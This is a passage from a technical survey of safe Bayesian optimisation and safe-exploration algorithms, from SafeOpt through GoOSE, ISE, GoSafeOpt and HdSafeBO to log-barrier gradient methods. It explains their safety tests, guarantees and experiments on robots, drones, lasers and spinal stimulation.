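No expanders remain on the right, so the search moves to setting 2. The slack there is 0.5, which raises the lower bound at setting 1 to 0.09, so the safe set grows to cover settings 1 through 9.

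With this kernel, the search can certify the neighbour of a setting at the edge of the safe set only if the edge setting has a slack of at least 0.41. Setting 9 has a slack of 0.3, so the search will never add setting 10 to the safe set, even if setting 10 is safe. It will also never reach setting 15, even if that is the best setting on the dial.

### The best reachable setting

SafeOpt's guarantee therefore covers only what a safe search can reach. To define this, Sui and colleagues start from the initial safe set and add every setting x for which some setting x′ already in the set satisfies

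s(x′) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0.

They repeat this until no more settings can be added to the set. The ε is needed because noisy measurements give the slack only up to some error. No algorithm that can estimate the slack only to within ε, and relies only on L, can certify a setting outside the final set.

Let f*_ε be the lowest objective value in that set. The theorem assumes a safe start, a valid L, bounded noise and a β large enough for the confidence bounds to hold throughout. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe, and after a finite number of queries the recommended setting x̂ satisfies

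f(x̂) ≤ f*_ε + ε.

The proof uses the fact that the intervals can only narrow while the safe set isn't growing. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next query enlarges the set or the set already contains everything reachable. Because the grid is finite, the set can grow only a finite number of times. The same argument applied to the possible optima shows that the algorithm eventually identifies a setting within ε of the best. A user can therefore stop when no possible optimum or expander has an interval wider than ε.

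The global optimum may be better than f*_ε, and the theorem does not bound the gap. On the dial, the difference in f between settings 6 and 15 could be any size.

### Films and spinal stimulation

The 2015 paper also tested SafeOpt on two sets of recorded data. One contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The algorithms could recommend only films the person had rated, and the safety threshold was the average of all ratings. For one user, the search began with *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, among them *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fell below the threshold on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*.

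The other data set came from rats with spinal cord injuries. It contained 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers. A configuration was safe if it kept the muscle response above a threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt rarely did and explored a large part of the reachable set.

These experiments support SafeOpt's safety test more than its method of choosing queries. The simpler rule without expanders was about as safe as SafeOpt on both data sets, and the settings chosen by the two methods had similar average values. On the film data, SafeOpt reached only a slightly larger set than the simpler rule did.

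### Several limits and a separate objective

On a real machine, the objective and the limits are usually different quantities. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case in their 2016 article. Their version treats the objective and the slacks as one function with an extra input that says which quantity is meant, so a single Gaussian process can model them all. With ℓ_f and u_f as the bounds on the objective, the steps become:

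- **Safe set:** settings at which the lower bound of every slack is at least zero.
- **Possible optima:** safe settings where ℓ_f(x) is no higher than the smallest u_f in the safe set. Only the objective matters here.
- **Expanders:** safe settings where the most favourable measurements would let at least one new setting pass the test for every slack.
- **Query:** the possible optimum or expander with the largest uncertainty in any of the measured quantities.

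This rule is still in use. Avery and colleagues define slack by comparing a new treatment with a standard treatment whose outcome is unobserved. They estimate the missing outcome but choose the next query in the same way.

Checking for expanders is slow because each check requires refitting the model with an imaginary measurement. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid most of these checks. They first find the most uncertain possible optimum, then check only the settings that are more uncertain than it, in descending order of uncertainty, and stop at the first expander.

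In the 30-flight drone search over two gains, the first three flights stayed close to the starting pair and established where the safe region was. The next flights were widely spaced and enlarged that region. Towards the end, the flights clustered around the best gains. The team had to set the performance threshold below the starting controller's performance. Otherwise the slack at the start would have been zero and no neighbouring pair could have passed the test.

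Choosing queries well can't make up for a safety limit that doesn't cover the actual danger. The drone later crashed for this reason, which led the team to limit its angular velocity.

The extended rule compares uncertainties in different quantities, such as a tracking error and an angular velocity, so its choice of query depends on their units. If typical uncertainties are 50 for the tracking error and 0.1 for the angular velocity, the uncertainty in the tracking error determines almost every query. The user therefore has to rescale the quantities sensibly before the search.

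### StageOpt: expand first, optimise afterwards

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which removes the need to compare the objective with the limits. StageOpt first queries the most uncertain expander at each step until the safe set stops growing. It then switches to ordinary Bayesian optimisation within that set, querying the setting with the smallest μ_f(x) − βσ_f(x).

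StageOpt's second stage favours settings that could be very good, whereas SafeOpt queries the most uncertain possible optimum, which may have a mediocre predicted value. Separating the two stages also means that the first needs no measurements of the objective, so a doctor could begin by asking only whether a stimulation is comfortable.

In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the objective, an imbalance that can mislead SafeOpt. Each algorithm made 100 queries, and StageOpt ended its first stage after 10 queries without growth in the safe set, or after 80 at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. But the gain was modest. The two algorithms expanded the set at a similar rate for the first 40 queries, and they performed about equally well in a simple test with one limit.

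The same test included a constrained method that does not certify settings as safe for the whole search. To make its overall risk comparable, Sui and colleagues capped its violation probability at 0.001 per query. This limit was so strict that the method failed to find the best setting.

StageOpt was then used to treat a patient with paralysis of all four limbs. Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, it chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode on the spinal cord to improve the patient's grip. It chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns outperformed the best one the physicians had found.

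The safety record is impressive for such a long search on a person. The improvement is harder to interpret, because the trial had only one patient and did not compare the method with another algorithm. The method assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same, although ten weeks of therapy might itself improve the grip.

The study also shows that full expansion can take many trials. The physicians believed the search had covered the whole safe region only after 300 to 400 of them. If the best pattern lay near the start, many of those trials were unnecessary.

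### GoOSE: check safety only where the objective calls for it

GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) avoids expanding the safe set when doing so does not help the objective. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause designed it as an addition to any ordinary optimiser in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. The optimiser suggests a parameter, and GoOSE finds out whether it is safe to evaluate.

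It keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the settings certified as safe. The optimistic set is larger and contains every setting that could still turn out to be safe and reachable, given the upper bounds on the slack. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The optimiser suggests a setting x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows the trial and returns the measured objective to the optimiser.
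3. If it is not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how useful they are for reaching x*, for example by their distance along a path to it.
4. It finds the certified settings that could help certify the highest-ranked target possible and measures the slack at the most uncertain of them.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until x* is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the latter case, the optimiser has to suggest something else.

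Suppose the objective in the dial example were a separate quantity, already known to get worse below setting 4. SafeOpt could still use its third query on setting 2, because that setting is an expander with a wide interval. With GoOSE, the optimiser would not suggest any setting below 4, so there would be no reason to query one.

In the worst case, the optimiser's suggestions lead GoOSE to explore everything reachable. GoOSE's bound on the number of safety queries covers this case and holds for any ranking in step 3, so any saving depends on the problem.

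Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions of one and two parameters. GoOSE had the lowest regret, which measures how far a method's queries fall short of the best reachable value. Its advantage was larger with two parameters, where the safe set has a longer boundary.

This comparison favours GoOSE in two ways. Regret penalises every poor query, even if the final recommendation is excellent. The objective and the slack were also the same function, so settings at the boundary, where SafeOpt and StageOpt make many of their queries, were bound to have the worst values. The test shows that GoOSE spends less time at bad settings, which is valuable on a system in daily use. It is weaker evidence of how many trials an engineer needs to find one good setting.

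The clearest comparison comes from a related problem, finding a safe route across a map. In 800 artificial grid worlds, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements to find a first path than SMDP, an earlier algorithm that explores as SafeOpt does and cannot take the destination into account. In a simulated Mars rover test with real terrain data, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SMDP, and SEO, an algorithm that aims for the destination, needed 38% as many. Most of the saving therefore came from aiming for the destination. GoOSE is also guaranteed to find a safe path if a reachable one exists, whereas SEO is not.

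### Choosing by information

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all query the most uncertain setting in some group, but measuring that setting may not reveal the most about its neighbours. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method, ISE, that estimates directly how much a measurement would reveal. ISE pairs each certified setting x, which it could query, with any other setting z whose safety may be in doubt. It chooses the pair for which a measurement at x is expected to reveal most about whether z is safe.

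The doubt about z is its entropy, which is highest when "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely. The paper approximates it by

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp( −(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2) ).

H(z) is 0.69 when the predicted slack is zero and about 0.11 when it is two standard deviations above zero. The information gained from a measurement at x is H(z) minus the expected value of H(z) after that measurement. With the approximation, this expected value has an exact formula and needs no simulation.

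At the start of the dial example, setting 7 has an entropy of 0.19. A measurement at setting 6 would reduce it by 0.084 on average, and one at setting 5 by only 0.037. The formula therefore ranks setting 6, which is nearer the edge, above setting 5, without first sorting settings into expanders and non-expanders.

ISE therefore needs no Lipschitz constant L to choose its queries. Bottero and colleagues tested how a wrong L affects StageOpt's expansion stage, using the slack e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is large on the left and falls towards 0.05 on the right. When L was too small, nearly every setting counted as an expander, and the search wasted queries on the left, where settings were clearly safe. When L was too large, no expanders remained once the slack got small, and expansion stopped. In that experiment a wrong L slowed the search without making it less safe, because both ISE and StageOpt certified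 settings with the Gaussian process alone.

On 100 random functions of two parameters, ISE enlarged the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any of the L values tried. But the L-free expander test of Berkenkamp and colleagues did about as well as ISE. Most of the gain on these functions therefore seems to come from removing L, which a user can do without adopting ISE.

ISE has a clearer advantage when some measurements are noisier than others. Its formula includes the noise at x, so it tends to choose settings where a measurement is reliable, whereas SafeOpt's rule uses only the model's uncertainty about the true value. In tests where the noise variance was ten times higher in one half of the parameter space, ISE expanded further than the StageOpt-like methods and found better settings within the same number of queries.

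None of this makes the safety test more reliable. The experiments used β = 2, which doesn't guarantee that the confidence bounds hold throughout a search. On the random functions, which matched the model, the average share of unsafe queries was at most 0.05% for every method. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with three controller parameters, it was 5.5% for ISE and 5.0% for StageOpt. At that rate, a search of 30 trials would include one or two unsafe queries on average.

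### One unit for safety and performance

ISE only explores. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) added an objective in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. For each certified setting, their algorithm, ISE-BO, computes how much information a query would give about the safety of some other setting and how much it would give about the best objective value. It queries the setting that would give the most information of either kind. Both quantities measure information, so the algorithm can compare them without separating the search into stages. The paper still advises giving the objective and the slack a similar scale.

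The experiments also show when a search needs to explore the edge of the safe set deliberately. The team compared ISE-BO with a version that stayed within the safe set but searched only for information about the best value. When the objective and the slack were the same random function, this version did about as well as ISE-BO, because the edge often looked promising. When they were independent functions, it did very badly, because it visited the edge only if the objective looked good there.

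In both cases, SafeOpt performed about as well as ISE-BO over 100 queries. ISE-BO did better on a one-parameter function designed to be difficult, where the search had to measure a region with very little slack precisely before it could pass through to the best setting. ISE-BO took those measurements once it had learned enough about a local optimum on the other side, while SafeOpt was slower unless L had a suitable value. The evidence supports ISE-BO mainly for narrow passages and uneven noise, and gives little reason to expect it to need fewer trials on ordinary problems.

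The 2022 paper proves that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty within it eventually becomes as small as desired. The 2024 paper proves the stronger result that, with high probability, ISE-BO certifies every reachable setting and reduces the uncertainty at the best of them below ε. A setting is reachable if every Gaussian process with valid bounds would certify it once the process's uncertainty over the current safe set was small enough. The proof applies to a finite grid and a slightly simplified selection rule, although the algorithm works with continuous parameters.

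Avoiding a grid matters because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the comparison on random functions, StageOpt had 700 points per parameter, which gives 490,000 settings for two parameters and would give 343 million for three. ISE replaces the grid with a numerical search over x and z together. This search requires no trials on the machine, but it has many local optima and twice as many variables as the machine has parameters, so it also becomes difficult as the number of parameters grows.

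## Reaching separate safe regions and handling many parameters

The search on the dial could never reach setting 15, because SafeOpt certifies settings as safe only by working outwards from those it has already tried. A search needs another source of information to find a better region beyond an unsafe gap.

### Switching controllers before a trial fails

SafeOpt observes a setting's slack only at the end of a trial. But a robot trial usually lasts several seconds, and a computer can monitor the robot's state throughout, meaning the positions and speeds that determine how it will move next. If the state becomes dangerous, the computer can switch to a controller known to be safe. This allows the search to try settings that it has not certified.

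Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, turned this idea into an algorithm with three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state until it finds nothing new.
2. Run certified settings from other starting states, to learn from which states the robot can recover and with which setting.
3. Try an uncertified setting. If the state reaches the edge of the recoverable region, switch to a setting that can recover from there.

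If an uncertified setting completes its trial without a switch, it joins the safe set and gives SafeOpt a second starting point to expand from. A setting that triggers a switch may still be safe, so GoSafe can try it again once the recoverable region has grown.

The team tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, tuning two controller gains. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 to map the recoverable states, the algorithm began trying uncertified gains. Most of those trials ended in a switch to the backup controller, but eventually one revealed a second safe region, with a controller slightly better than the best in the first. The pendulum did not fall in any run.

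A constrained method that tolerates failures found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Part of its speed came from a longer length-scale, chosen to speed up exploration. Even so, GoSafe needed over 100 extra trials to avoid those failures and improved only slightly on SafeOpt.

### Learning the backups for free

Mapping the recoverable states requires a grid over states as well as settings. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, consider this infeasible for all but the simplest systems. The position and velocity of a robot arm's tip alone make up six state dimensions. GoSafeOpt avoids the mapping by using its safe trials. A controller that completes a safe trial is also safe from every state it passed through, because restarting it there would produce the rest of the same motion. Each safe trial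 therefore supplies many states from which that controller can serve as a backup.

While GoSafeOpt tries an uncertified setting, it checks each new measurement of the state z. The trial may continue as long as some stored pair, a setting x_b and a state z_b, satisfies

ℓ(x_b) ≥ L_z (‖z − z_b‖ + Ξ)

for every limit. Here ℓ(x_b) is the lower confidence bound on the backup's slack, L_z bounds how fast the slack changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements. With ℓ(x_b) = 0.3, L_z = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the robot has to stay within 0.1 of the stored state.

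The allowance for Ξ makes the switch safe. The state moves by at most Ξ between one measurement and the next, so if the check passes at the first and fails at the second, the backup that passed still has a slack of at least zero from the new state.

These rules require more from the user than SafeOpt does. The computer must measure the full state, and that state alone must determine what happens next. The user has to supply L_z and Ξ, and Sukhija and colleagues concede that Ξ can be hard to estimate. The limit must also apply to the worst value during a trial, such as the smallest distance from a wall. A limit on total energy use would not work, because the parts of the trial before and after a switch could each stay within the limit but exceed it together.

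Given these assumptions and a valid β, every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including those that end in a switch. The guarantee of finding the best setting requires more conditions. It does not hold if the best controller always takes the robot through states far from any stored backup, because GoSafeOpt will interrupt that controller every time.

The clearest evidence that GoSafeOpt can reach a separate safe region comes from a simulated robot arm with two parameters, where a grid search had confirmed that such a region existed. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller, while GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe. The failures occurred during its ordinary SafeOpt steps, not when it tried uncertified settings.

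The team tuned three parameters on a real Franka arm to make it follow a path close to a wall. GoSafeOpt completed three runs of 50 trials each without a failure and found a better controller than SafeOptSwarm, a variant of SafeOpt for more parameters. In two of the three directions it chose a gain 20% above the manufacturer's, the highest value allowed. But the team could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so the result is better evidence of safe switching than of crossing a gap between regions.

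### Borrowing a start from earlier tasks

A search can also get past a gap between safe regions by starting on both sides of it. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune mobile-network antennas using starting data from similar antennas that are already tuned. Testing one antenna setting can take a day.

To tune the tilt of a new antenna, the CoSBO algorithm first finds the antenna whose response to another parameter, beam width, correlates best with the new one's. It then adds ten of that antenna's data points on tilt to the new antenna's Gaussian process. Each added point includes the correlation as an extra input, so it influences the model less than a direct measurement would. SafeOpt then tunes the tilt. In one example, the added data created three separate safe regions, and SafeOpt explored all of them.

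In simulations of 15 networks, CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt, which could save a week on a live network. The two methods performed similarly for beam width. Using information from a poorly correlated antenna didn't help, but it didn't slow the search either.

The method's safety is less certain. CoSBO may class a tilt as safe for one antenna because it was safe on another. This is justified only if antennas that respond similarly to beam width also respond similarly to tilt. The simulations scored each method only by the best value it found, so they do not show whether borrowed data led to unsafe trials. They also rescaled each function using its true minimum and maximum, which an operator would have to estimate.

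### How the grid and the matrix grow

Having more parameters creates a different problem. SafeOpt applies its safety test to every point on a grid, and with 100 values per parameter the grid has 100ᵈ points:

| Parameters | Grid points | Time per round at a million points per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |

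A coarser grid can stop the search. In the earlier example with the drone's kernel, one query certified as safe the gains within about 0.009 of the tried pair. The drone's grid had 100 values per gain, about 0.007 apart, so the nearest neighbours were certified. With 50 values per gain, the nearest neighbours would be 0.014 away, so the query would certify nothing new.

The Gaussian process adds computation of its own, because its formulas contain the inverse of K + vI, a matrix with one row and one column per query. For n queries, the standard method eliminates the n rows one at a time, and each elimination changes up to n² entries. This takes about n³ operations, so doubling the number of queries multiplies the work by eight.

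For a search of 30 flights, n³ is only 27,000, a negligible amount of computation. But every expander check refits the model, so a large grid requires repeating the matrix calculation many times.

### A swarm in place of the grid

SafeOptSwarm (Duivenvoorden and co-authors, 2017) replaces the grid with a swarm of candidate settings, called particles, that move through the continuous parameter space. Each particle is drawn towards the best position it has found and the best position the whole swarm has found. The Gaussian process scores these positions, so moving the particles requires no trials on the machine.

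As Kim and colleagues describe it, the particles start from settings in the safe set. A new setting joins the set only if its lower confidence bound is above the safety threshold and it is far enough from the settings already there. The distance requirement keeps the set small.

A swarm can miss a promising setting that a full grid would include, so SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting does not apply to the swarm method. Usmanova and colleagues call the method a heuristic. It had no failures in Sukhija and colleagues' tests with three and four parameters.

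### One line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) replaces a search over many parameters with a series of one-dimensional searches. Its algorithm, LineBO, draws a straight line through the best setting so far, searches along it, and draws the next line through the best setting on that line. A hundred points are enough to cover a line, however many parameters the machine has. The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt to search each line and certify every query on it.

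Without safety limits, LineBO with random directions converges quickly near a local optimum. If the objective is strongly convex there and the kernel is squared exponential, the expected error after T queries is at most proportional to

d^(3/2) · √(log T / T).

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this bound by about 2.8, whereas it squares the size of a grid.

Finding the global optimum is much slower. The bound for global search depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function varies. With an effective dimension of 11, halving the error takes 32 times as many lines.

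Safety limits also cause difficulties, because SafeOpt can follow a line only while it stays inside the safe set. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped safe set, where SafeOpt can follow the bend but LineBO may not. To get from one arm to the other, LineBO would have to pass through the bottom of the U, and nothing in its search favours going there if the settings are worse.

Usmanova and colleagues describe a similar failure when the best setting lies on the boundary of the safe set. Near the boundary, most directions that improve the objective leave the safe set. If the only safe improvements in a two-parameter problem lie within a 10-degree wedge, about one random line in 18 enters it, and the wedge narrows as the search approaches the best setting. In their tests with up to 20 parameters, LineBO struggled when the optimum was on the boundary but could be very efficient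 when they moved the limit far enough away. This is a serious weakness for controllers such as the Franka arm's, where more aggressive settings perform better until they become dangerous.

Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that turns fast electrons into X-ray pulses. They adjusted between 5 and 40 parameters to increase the pulse energy. LineBO reached higher energies faster than Nelder–Mead, a standard method that needs no gradients. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the previous expert setting.

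The safe version kept the pulse energy above a required minimum. This is a mild safety constraint, since breaking it would only have given users a weak beam. The test did not include the more worrying limit, on lost electrons, because the loss monitors were unavailable. The evidence is also thin, because each method ran only twice in the comparison and the 40-parameter result comes from a single run.

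*BOIDS* (2024) says LineBO is no longer competitive with recent methods on high-dimensional problems in general. It suggests this is likely because searching in random directions wastes effort and a line contains few of the possible settings.

### Accepting some violations in return for scale

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents HdSafeBO, an algorithm for problems with hundreds or thousands of parameters, such as controlling the muscles of a body. HdSafeBO compresses the parameters into fewer dimensions, then searches a box around the best safe setting so far. The box doubles in width after a series of safe improvements and halves after a series of trials that were unsafe or brought no improvement.

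HdSafeBO also relaxes the safety demand. Each query needs to be safe only with a probability of at least p, which the user chooses. A setting passes if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0, where Φ(β) ≤ 1 − p,

and Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below β. For p = 0.95, β can be at most −1.64, so the test is an ordinary lower confidence bound. For p = 0.4, β can be as high as 0.25. A setting with a predicted slack of −0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.1 then passes, although it has only a 42% chance of being safe.

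The strategy that Wei and colleagues call optimistic is optimistic only when p, the required probability that each query is safe, is below 0.5. The search may then try settings that are more likely to be unsafe than safe, so it can jump between separate safe regions without a backup controller. A higher p removes this advantage, and the requirement is still much weaker than the original safety requirement because it applies to each query separately rather than to the whole search.

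The paper also bounds the expected total violation, which adds up how far the slack falls below zero over all T queries. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this total is at most

(1 − p) √(T γ_T).

A bound on the total violation only loosely limits the worst single violation, which is what matters for a fragile machine. Both guarantees also assume that the slack is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the compression preserves distances between settings, which it may do only approximately in practice.

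HdSafeBO can handle problems with too many parameters for SafeOpt. On random functions of 1,000 parameters that varied in only 40 directions, SafeOpt could not expand its initial safe set at all. HdSafeBO found better settings than five other methods, including LineBO, with a higher share of safe queries. These functions matched the model's assumptions by construction. HdSafeBO was also used on a musculoskeletal system with 55 hand-related muscles and in experiments on human movement under neural stimulation.

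### Predictions without a matrix

All these methods still use a Gaussian process. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replace it with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements:

μ(x) = Σ w_t y_t / Σ w_t.

The weight w_t depends on the distance between x and the tried setting x_t, and it is zero beyond a chosen bandwidth λ. Predictions don't require inverting a matrix, so the computation for each one grows in proportion to the number of queries, or more slowly with an efficient implementation.

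The error bound has two terms. The first is Lλ, because every measurement in the average comes from within λ of x, where the true values differ from s(x) by at most that much. The second comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate nearby. The resulting algorithm, CoLSafe, uses this bound and L to certify settings as safe, and otherwise chooses its queries as SafeOpt does. It needs a valid L but no bound on the RKHS norm.

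The drawback is that the Lλ term does not shrink as the number of trials grows. With the paper's settings, L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, it stays at 0.875. A smaller λ reduces the term but leaves fewer measurements in each average.

In a simulation with two parameters, CoLSafe's safe set grew quickly but had stopped growing by trial 60, while SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger. On a laptop, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose the setting for the last of 410 trials, and CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. A single matrix inversion at that size takes roughly 410³, or 69 million, operations, which is too few to account for the hour. SafeOpt probably spent most of that time repeating calculations across the grid.

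On a real Franka arm with three parameters to tune, CoLSafe had no failures and improved the controller faster than SafeOpt. Its saving in computation matters more when each test is short. Waiting an hour for computation is too long between five-second flights but acceptable for an antenna that takes a day to test. CoLSafe still uses a grid, so it reduces the computation needed to check each point but not the number of points.

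### Gradients from a Gaussian process

Local Bayesian optimisation combines the two families. It fits a Gaussian process but concentrates on the area around the current setting, and some versions use the model to estimate which way is downhill. When the kernel is smooth enough, differentiating the prediction gives an estimate of the gradient:

∇μ(x) = ∇k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y.

The model also gives the uncertainty of this gradient estimate. Take one parameter, a squared exponential kernel with variance and length-scale 1, and measurement errors of 0.01. Two queries 0.05 to either side of the current setting give the slope with an uncertainty of 0.14, about the same as the simple difference method. Queries 0.3 to either side reduce the uncertainty to 0.04, which already accounts for curvature between them. Earlier queries some distance away can therefore help estimate the gradient, so the search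 needs fewer new trials close to the current setting. However, the estimate depends on the choice of kernel.

Kirschner and colleagues used such gradients to choose LineBO's directions on the laser. Their procedure draws a random function from the Gaussian process, takes a small step along its gradient, measures the result and updates the model. After about d such steps, the gradient of the model's prediction gives the direction of the next line. Choosing directions this way sped up local convergence in their experiments, but it was not better on every test problem.

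An estimated gradient doesn't make the next step safe, because it describes the objective, not the distance to a safety limit. If SafeOpt searches along a line, its guarantee covers every query on that line, whatever the line's direction. The small steps used to determine the direction are off the line, so the guarantee covers them only if they also pass SafeOpt's test. Testing both the small steps and the queries on the line would keep every query safe with SafeOpt's probability, provided the kernel and norm bound were valid. Other local methods have weaker guarantees. HdSafeBO permits violations by design, and Wei and colleagues count SCBO, a local method for constrained problems, among those that neglect safety during the search.

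## Safe gradient steps with a logarithmic barrier

LB-SGD, the algorithm by Usmanova and colleagues, combines log barriers (LB) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent with noisy gradients. It measures the objective and the slack of every limit. A penalty based on the slack turns each step away from nearby limits, which keeps the search from getting stuck at one. The slack also determines how long each step can be, which keeps the search safe.

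### A penalty that grows near the limits

LB-SGD replaces the constrained problem with the unconstrained problem of minimising

B(x) = f(x) − η Σ log s_i(x),

where η is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. The term −log s_i(x) is 0 at a slack of 1, 2.3 at 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001, and it grows without limit as the slack approaches zero. The gradient is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) − η Σ ∇s_i(x) / s_i(x).

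A step against this gradient combines a downhill move in f with a move that raises each slack, weighted by η/s_i(x) for limit i. With η = 0.01, the weight is 0.01 at a slack of 1 and 10 at a slack of 0.001. The search therefore behaves almost like ordinary gradient descent until it gets close to a limit, where the penalty outweighs the objective and turns the step away.

In the earlier example of minimising f(x) = x subject to x − 1 ≥ 0, the gradient of B is 1 − η/(x − 1). With η = 0.01, the gradient is positive above x = 1.01, so the search moves down towards the limit, and negative between 1 and 1.01, so the search moves back up. The search settles at 1.01 instead of the true optimum of 1. A smaller η would bring it closer.

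The setting 1.01 is also the ε-KKT point from that example. More generally, any safe setting where ‖∇B(x)‖ ≤ η is an ε-KKT point with ε = η. This follows from choosing λ_i = η/s_i(x), since λ_i s_i(x) then equals η and ∇f(x) − Σ λ_i ∇s_i(x) equals ∇B(x).

For non-convex problems, LB-SGD stops when its estimate of ∇B has length at most 3η/4, which leaves η/4 for estimation error. The result is stronger for convex problems, where the objective value comes within about mη of the best safe value, up to a logarithmic factor. Here m is the number of limits.

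### Why the penalty alone is not enough

The penalty is infinite at the limit, but a step of finite length can still jump over the limit because the algorithm knows the gradient only at its current setting. In the example, the gradient of B at x = 1.5 is 0.98. With γ = 1, the next setting is 0.52, where the slack is −0.48.

A step away from the limit can also be dangerous if it is too large. At x = 1.001 the gradient is −9, so the same γ moves the search to about 10, possibly past another limit on the far side. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), which uses the same barrier to train decision-making programs, identifies the choice of step size as the method's main challenge.

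### How long a step can be

Let α be the slack at the current setting, r the length of the step and θ the slope of the slack along the step. The smoothness constant M guarantees that the slack after the step is at least

α − |θ|r − (M/2)r².

LB-SGD requires this to be at least α/2. Solving the quadratic equation gives the longest step that qualifies:

r = α / ( |θ| + √(θ² + αM) ).

The square root is at most |θ| + √(αM), so the simpler rule

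r ≤ α / ( 2|θ| + √(αM) )

never allows a longer step. LB-SGD uses this simpler rule. It computes the bound for every limit and keeps to the shortest.

If the slack is 0.6 and falls at a rate of 1.5 along the step, with M = 2, the rule allows a step length of 0.6/(3 + 1.095), or about 0.147. In the worst case, the slack then drops by 0.220 because of the slope and by 0.021 because of the curvature, which leaves about 0.36. The exact solution would allow a step of 0.179 and leave 0.30.

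An older rule uses the Lipschitz constant L and allows a length of α/(2L). The next table compares the two for M = 2 and L = 2:

| Slack α | Slope \|θ\| along the step | Length allowed by M | Length allowed by L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.150 |
| 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.015 |

The two rules give similar step lengths when a step heads straight for the limit, but the rule based on M allows much longer steps parallel to the limit. This matters because the best setting is often at a limit, and the search then has to move along it.

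Interior-point methods, which use barriers to approach an optimum from inside the allowed region, date from the 1960s, but they usually need second derivatives. In *Worst-case iteration bounds for log barrier methods on problems with nonconvex constraints* (2018), Hinder and Ye analysed plain gradient descent on the barrier, with exact gradients and a step length based on L. In *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019), Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour extended the approach to problems where only noisy function values are available. Their bound on the number of queries grew as d³/ε⁷ and covered only a single limit. Their *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) allowed several limits, including ones with kinks, but the query bound rose to d³/ε⁹. LB-SGD again assumes smooth functions and replaces L with M in the step rule.

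LB-SGD also has a second bound on γ, which ensures that the step actually lowers B. The gradient of B changes quickly near a limit, so a step that is safe can still overshoot the lowest point of B along its path. To prevent this, γ must be at most 1/M_B, where

M_B = M₀ + 10η Σ M_i/α_i + 8η Σ θ_i²/α_i²

and M₀ is the smoothness constant of the objective. With η = 0.1, M₀ = 2 and the single limit from the example, M_B is about 10 at a slack of 0.6 and about 535 at a slack of 0.06. The largest allowed γ falls from 0.097 to 0.0019.

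### What the barrier adds to a safe step

The safety rule holds for any direction, so gradient descent on f alone would be just as safe with the same bound on step length. But it could stall if it approached a limit at an angle and the best setting lay further along that limit. Each step could use up as much as half of the remaining slack, so the steps would shrink towards zero and the search would stop near where it first met the limit.

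The barrier prevents this by keeping the slacks away from zero. Usmanova and colleagues prove that when the smallest slack becomes tiny relative to η, the penalty dominates the step and the product of the small slacks stops falling. One slack may still shrink while another grows, but none falls below cη, where c is a positive constant. This bound also keeps γ from falling below a fixed multiple of η, so the search can continue.

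### Replacing exact values with confidence bounds

A real machine does not reveal α or θ exactly. LB-SGD measures n times at each setting, averages the results and puts pessimistic values into both bounds on the step:

- **for α:** the average measured slack minus (σ/√n)√(ln(1/δ));
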